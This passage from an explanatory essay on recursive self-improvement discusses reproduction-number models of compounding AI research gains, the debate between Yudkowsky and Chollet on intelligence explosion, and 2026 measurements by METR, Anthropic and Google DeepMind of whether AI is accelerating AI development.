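Delay limits how fast an advantage can grow but does not change the threshold. However fast research is, a gain cannot compound until it reaches a successor. With a delay of τ years, an advantage grows at a rate of at most ln(R_AI)/τ. For R_AI = 1.2 and a delay of six months, the advantage takes at least 1.9 years to double.

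In the paper's simulations, progress gets harder without limit as capability approaches the frontier of the current research paradigm, so any self-amplification eventually stops. Without feedback from AI, the simulated field takes 24 years to reach a chosen threshold for general intelligence. Feedback too weak to amplify itself shortens this to 21.4 years. With stronger feedback, the field takes 12.9 years, and R_AI rises slightly above 1 but falls back before the field reaches the threshold. The parameters are illustrative, so these times are not forecasts.

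The simulations show why a fast-rising benchmark score is poor evidence of a self-amplifying loop. In this model, more money and researchers speed up progress without changing R_AI. A loop that has just crossed the threshold may also look like ordinary progress for some time. Laboratories can be below the threshold individually but above it together. If two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.8 and pass on gains worth 0.3 to each other, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1.

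### Yudkowsky and Chollet

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, restated Good's argument as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much additional ability a mind gets back when it applies its abilities to improving itself. Yudkowsky compared this with a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average, and grows if it causes more than one.

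His main evidence was human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and each further improvement apparently did not take natural selection exponentially longer. He inferred that the returns to better brain design had not dropped sharply over that range. He also argued that judging by the history of technology would lead us to underestimate what an AI could do, because human brains stayed the same while technology improved. Researchers who ran on the computers they were improving would get faster with every generation of chips.

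In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet answered such claims by arguing that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems and that a brain depends on its body, environment and culture. In his view, most human ability lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions, so making one mind more powerful would not remove the limits outside it. He added that no human has single-handedly designed an intelligence greater than their own, and he saw no reason to expect a somewhat smarter machine to do so.

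In his view, civilisation improves itself, but its progress has not become explosive. Science gets exponentially more people and better tools but advances at a roughly linear pace. Early researchers in a field take the easiest discoveries, coordination gets harder as the field grows, and newcomers need longer training.

This observation is less decisive about r than it seems, because if progress means doublings of efficiency, exponentially growing effort produces linear progress at any constant r, whether 0.7 or 1.2. Chollet and Yudkowsky disagreed about what happens once efficiency determines how much effort goes in. Chollet expected new bottlenecks to cancel the benefit, while Yudkowsky thought human brains had been the bottleneck and AI could remove it. Evolution is weak evidence on this point, because natural selection did not run on the brains it was improving.

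### Evidence from laboratories in 2026

The most detailed measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on a combined index of benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

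Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered this figure very uncertain. Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier rate may have been unusually low. Outsiders cannot check the attribution because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful before releasing the public version. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR as saying that other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.

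Individual productivity is a much less reliable measure. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started instead from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, under standard economic assumptions and if the code was as good and concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if one of these figures is correct, the laboratory as a whole may have sped up by less, because experiments and decisions also take time.

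Doubling the pace of research is substantial, but it does not show that r or R_AI is above 1. Suppose AI assistance makes research twice as fast and then stops improving. At r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.8 times as much effort as the one before, so a single further doubling cancels most of the speedup. For the loop to amplify itself, each new model must speed up research further, and by more than the difficulty rises. Within a single system, MetaRSI's gains shrank from round to round even though it kept revising its improvement procedure.

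According to the Russian-language article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), Google DeepMind's own October report on the model Gemini 4 Argon found no significant overall acceleration of AI research. AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of changes. An internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. This 30% increase was not statistically significant, so the data are consistent with either no acceleration or a moderate one. Argon itself scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more investment and compute.

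However, in an interview on 30 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited advances in recursive self-improvement for the faster pace of its recent models (Mint, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, 2026). The laboratory had released several models between the two statements, so both may have been accurate when made. The October report deserves more weight for the period it covers because it includes a measurement of the effect, and Mint's article does not.

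Benchmark scores can also start rising faster because of a new training method, without any feedback loop from AI-assisted research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures had sped up compared with a steady trend since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

People still make many of the key research decisions. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ*, they remain essential at Google DeepMind for choosing directions, designing experiments and diagnosing training problems. METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. AI may therefore greatly speed up coding and experiments while human judgment remains the kind of bottleneck Chollet described.

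Chollet's expectation of roughly linear progress fits the evidence less well, because Anthropic's pace nearly doubled without faster growth in training compute. Yudkowsky's argument holds only if the gains keep compounding, which means the models that Anthropic built during its faster year would have to speed up the next year's research by more than their predecessors did. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that even the present speedup is hard to quantify.
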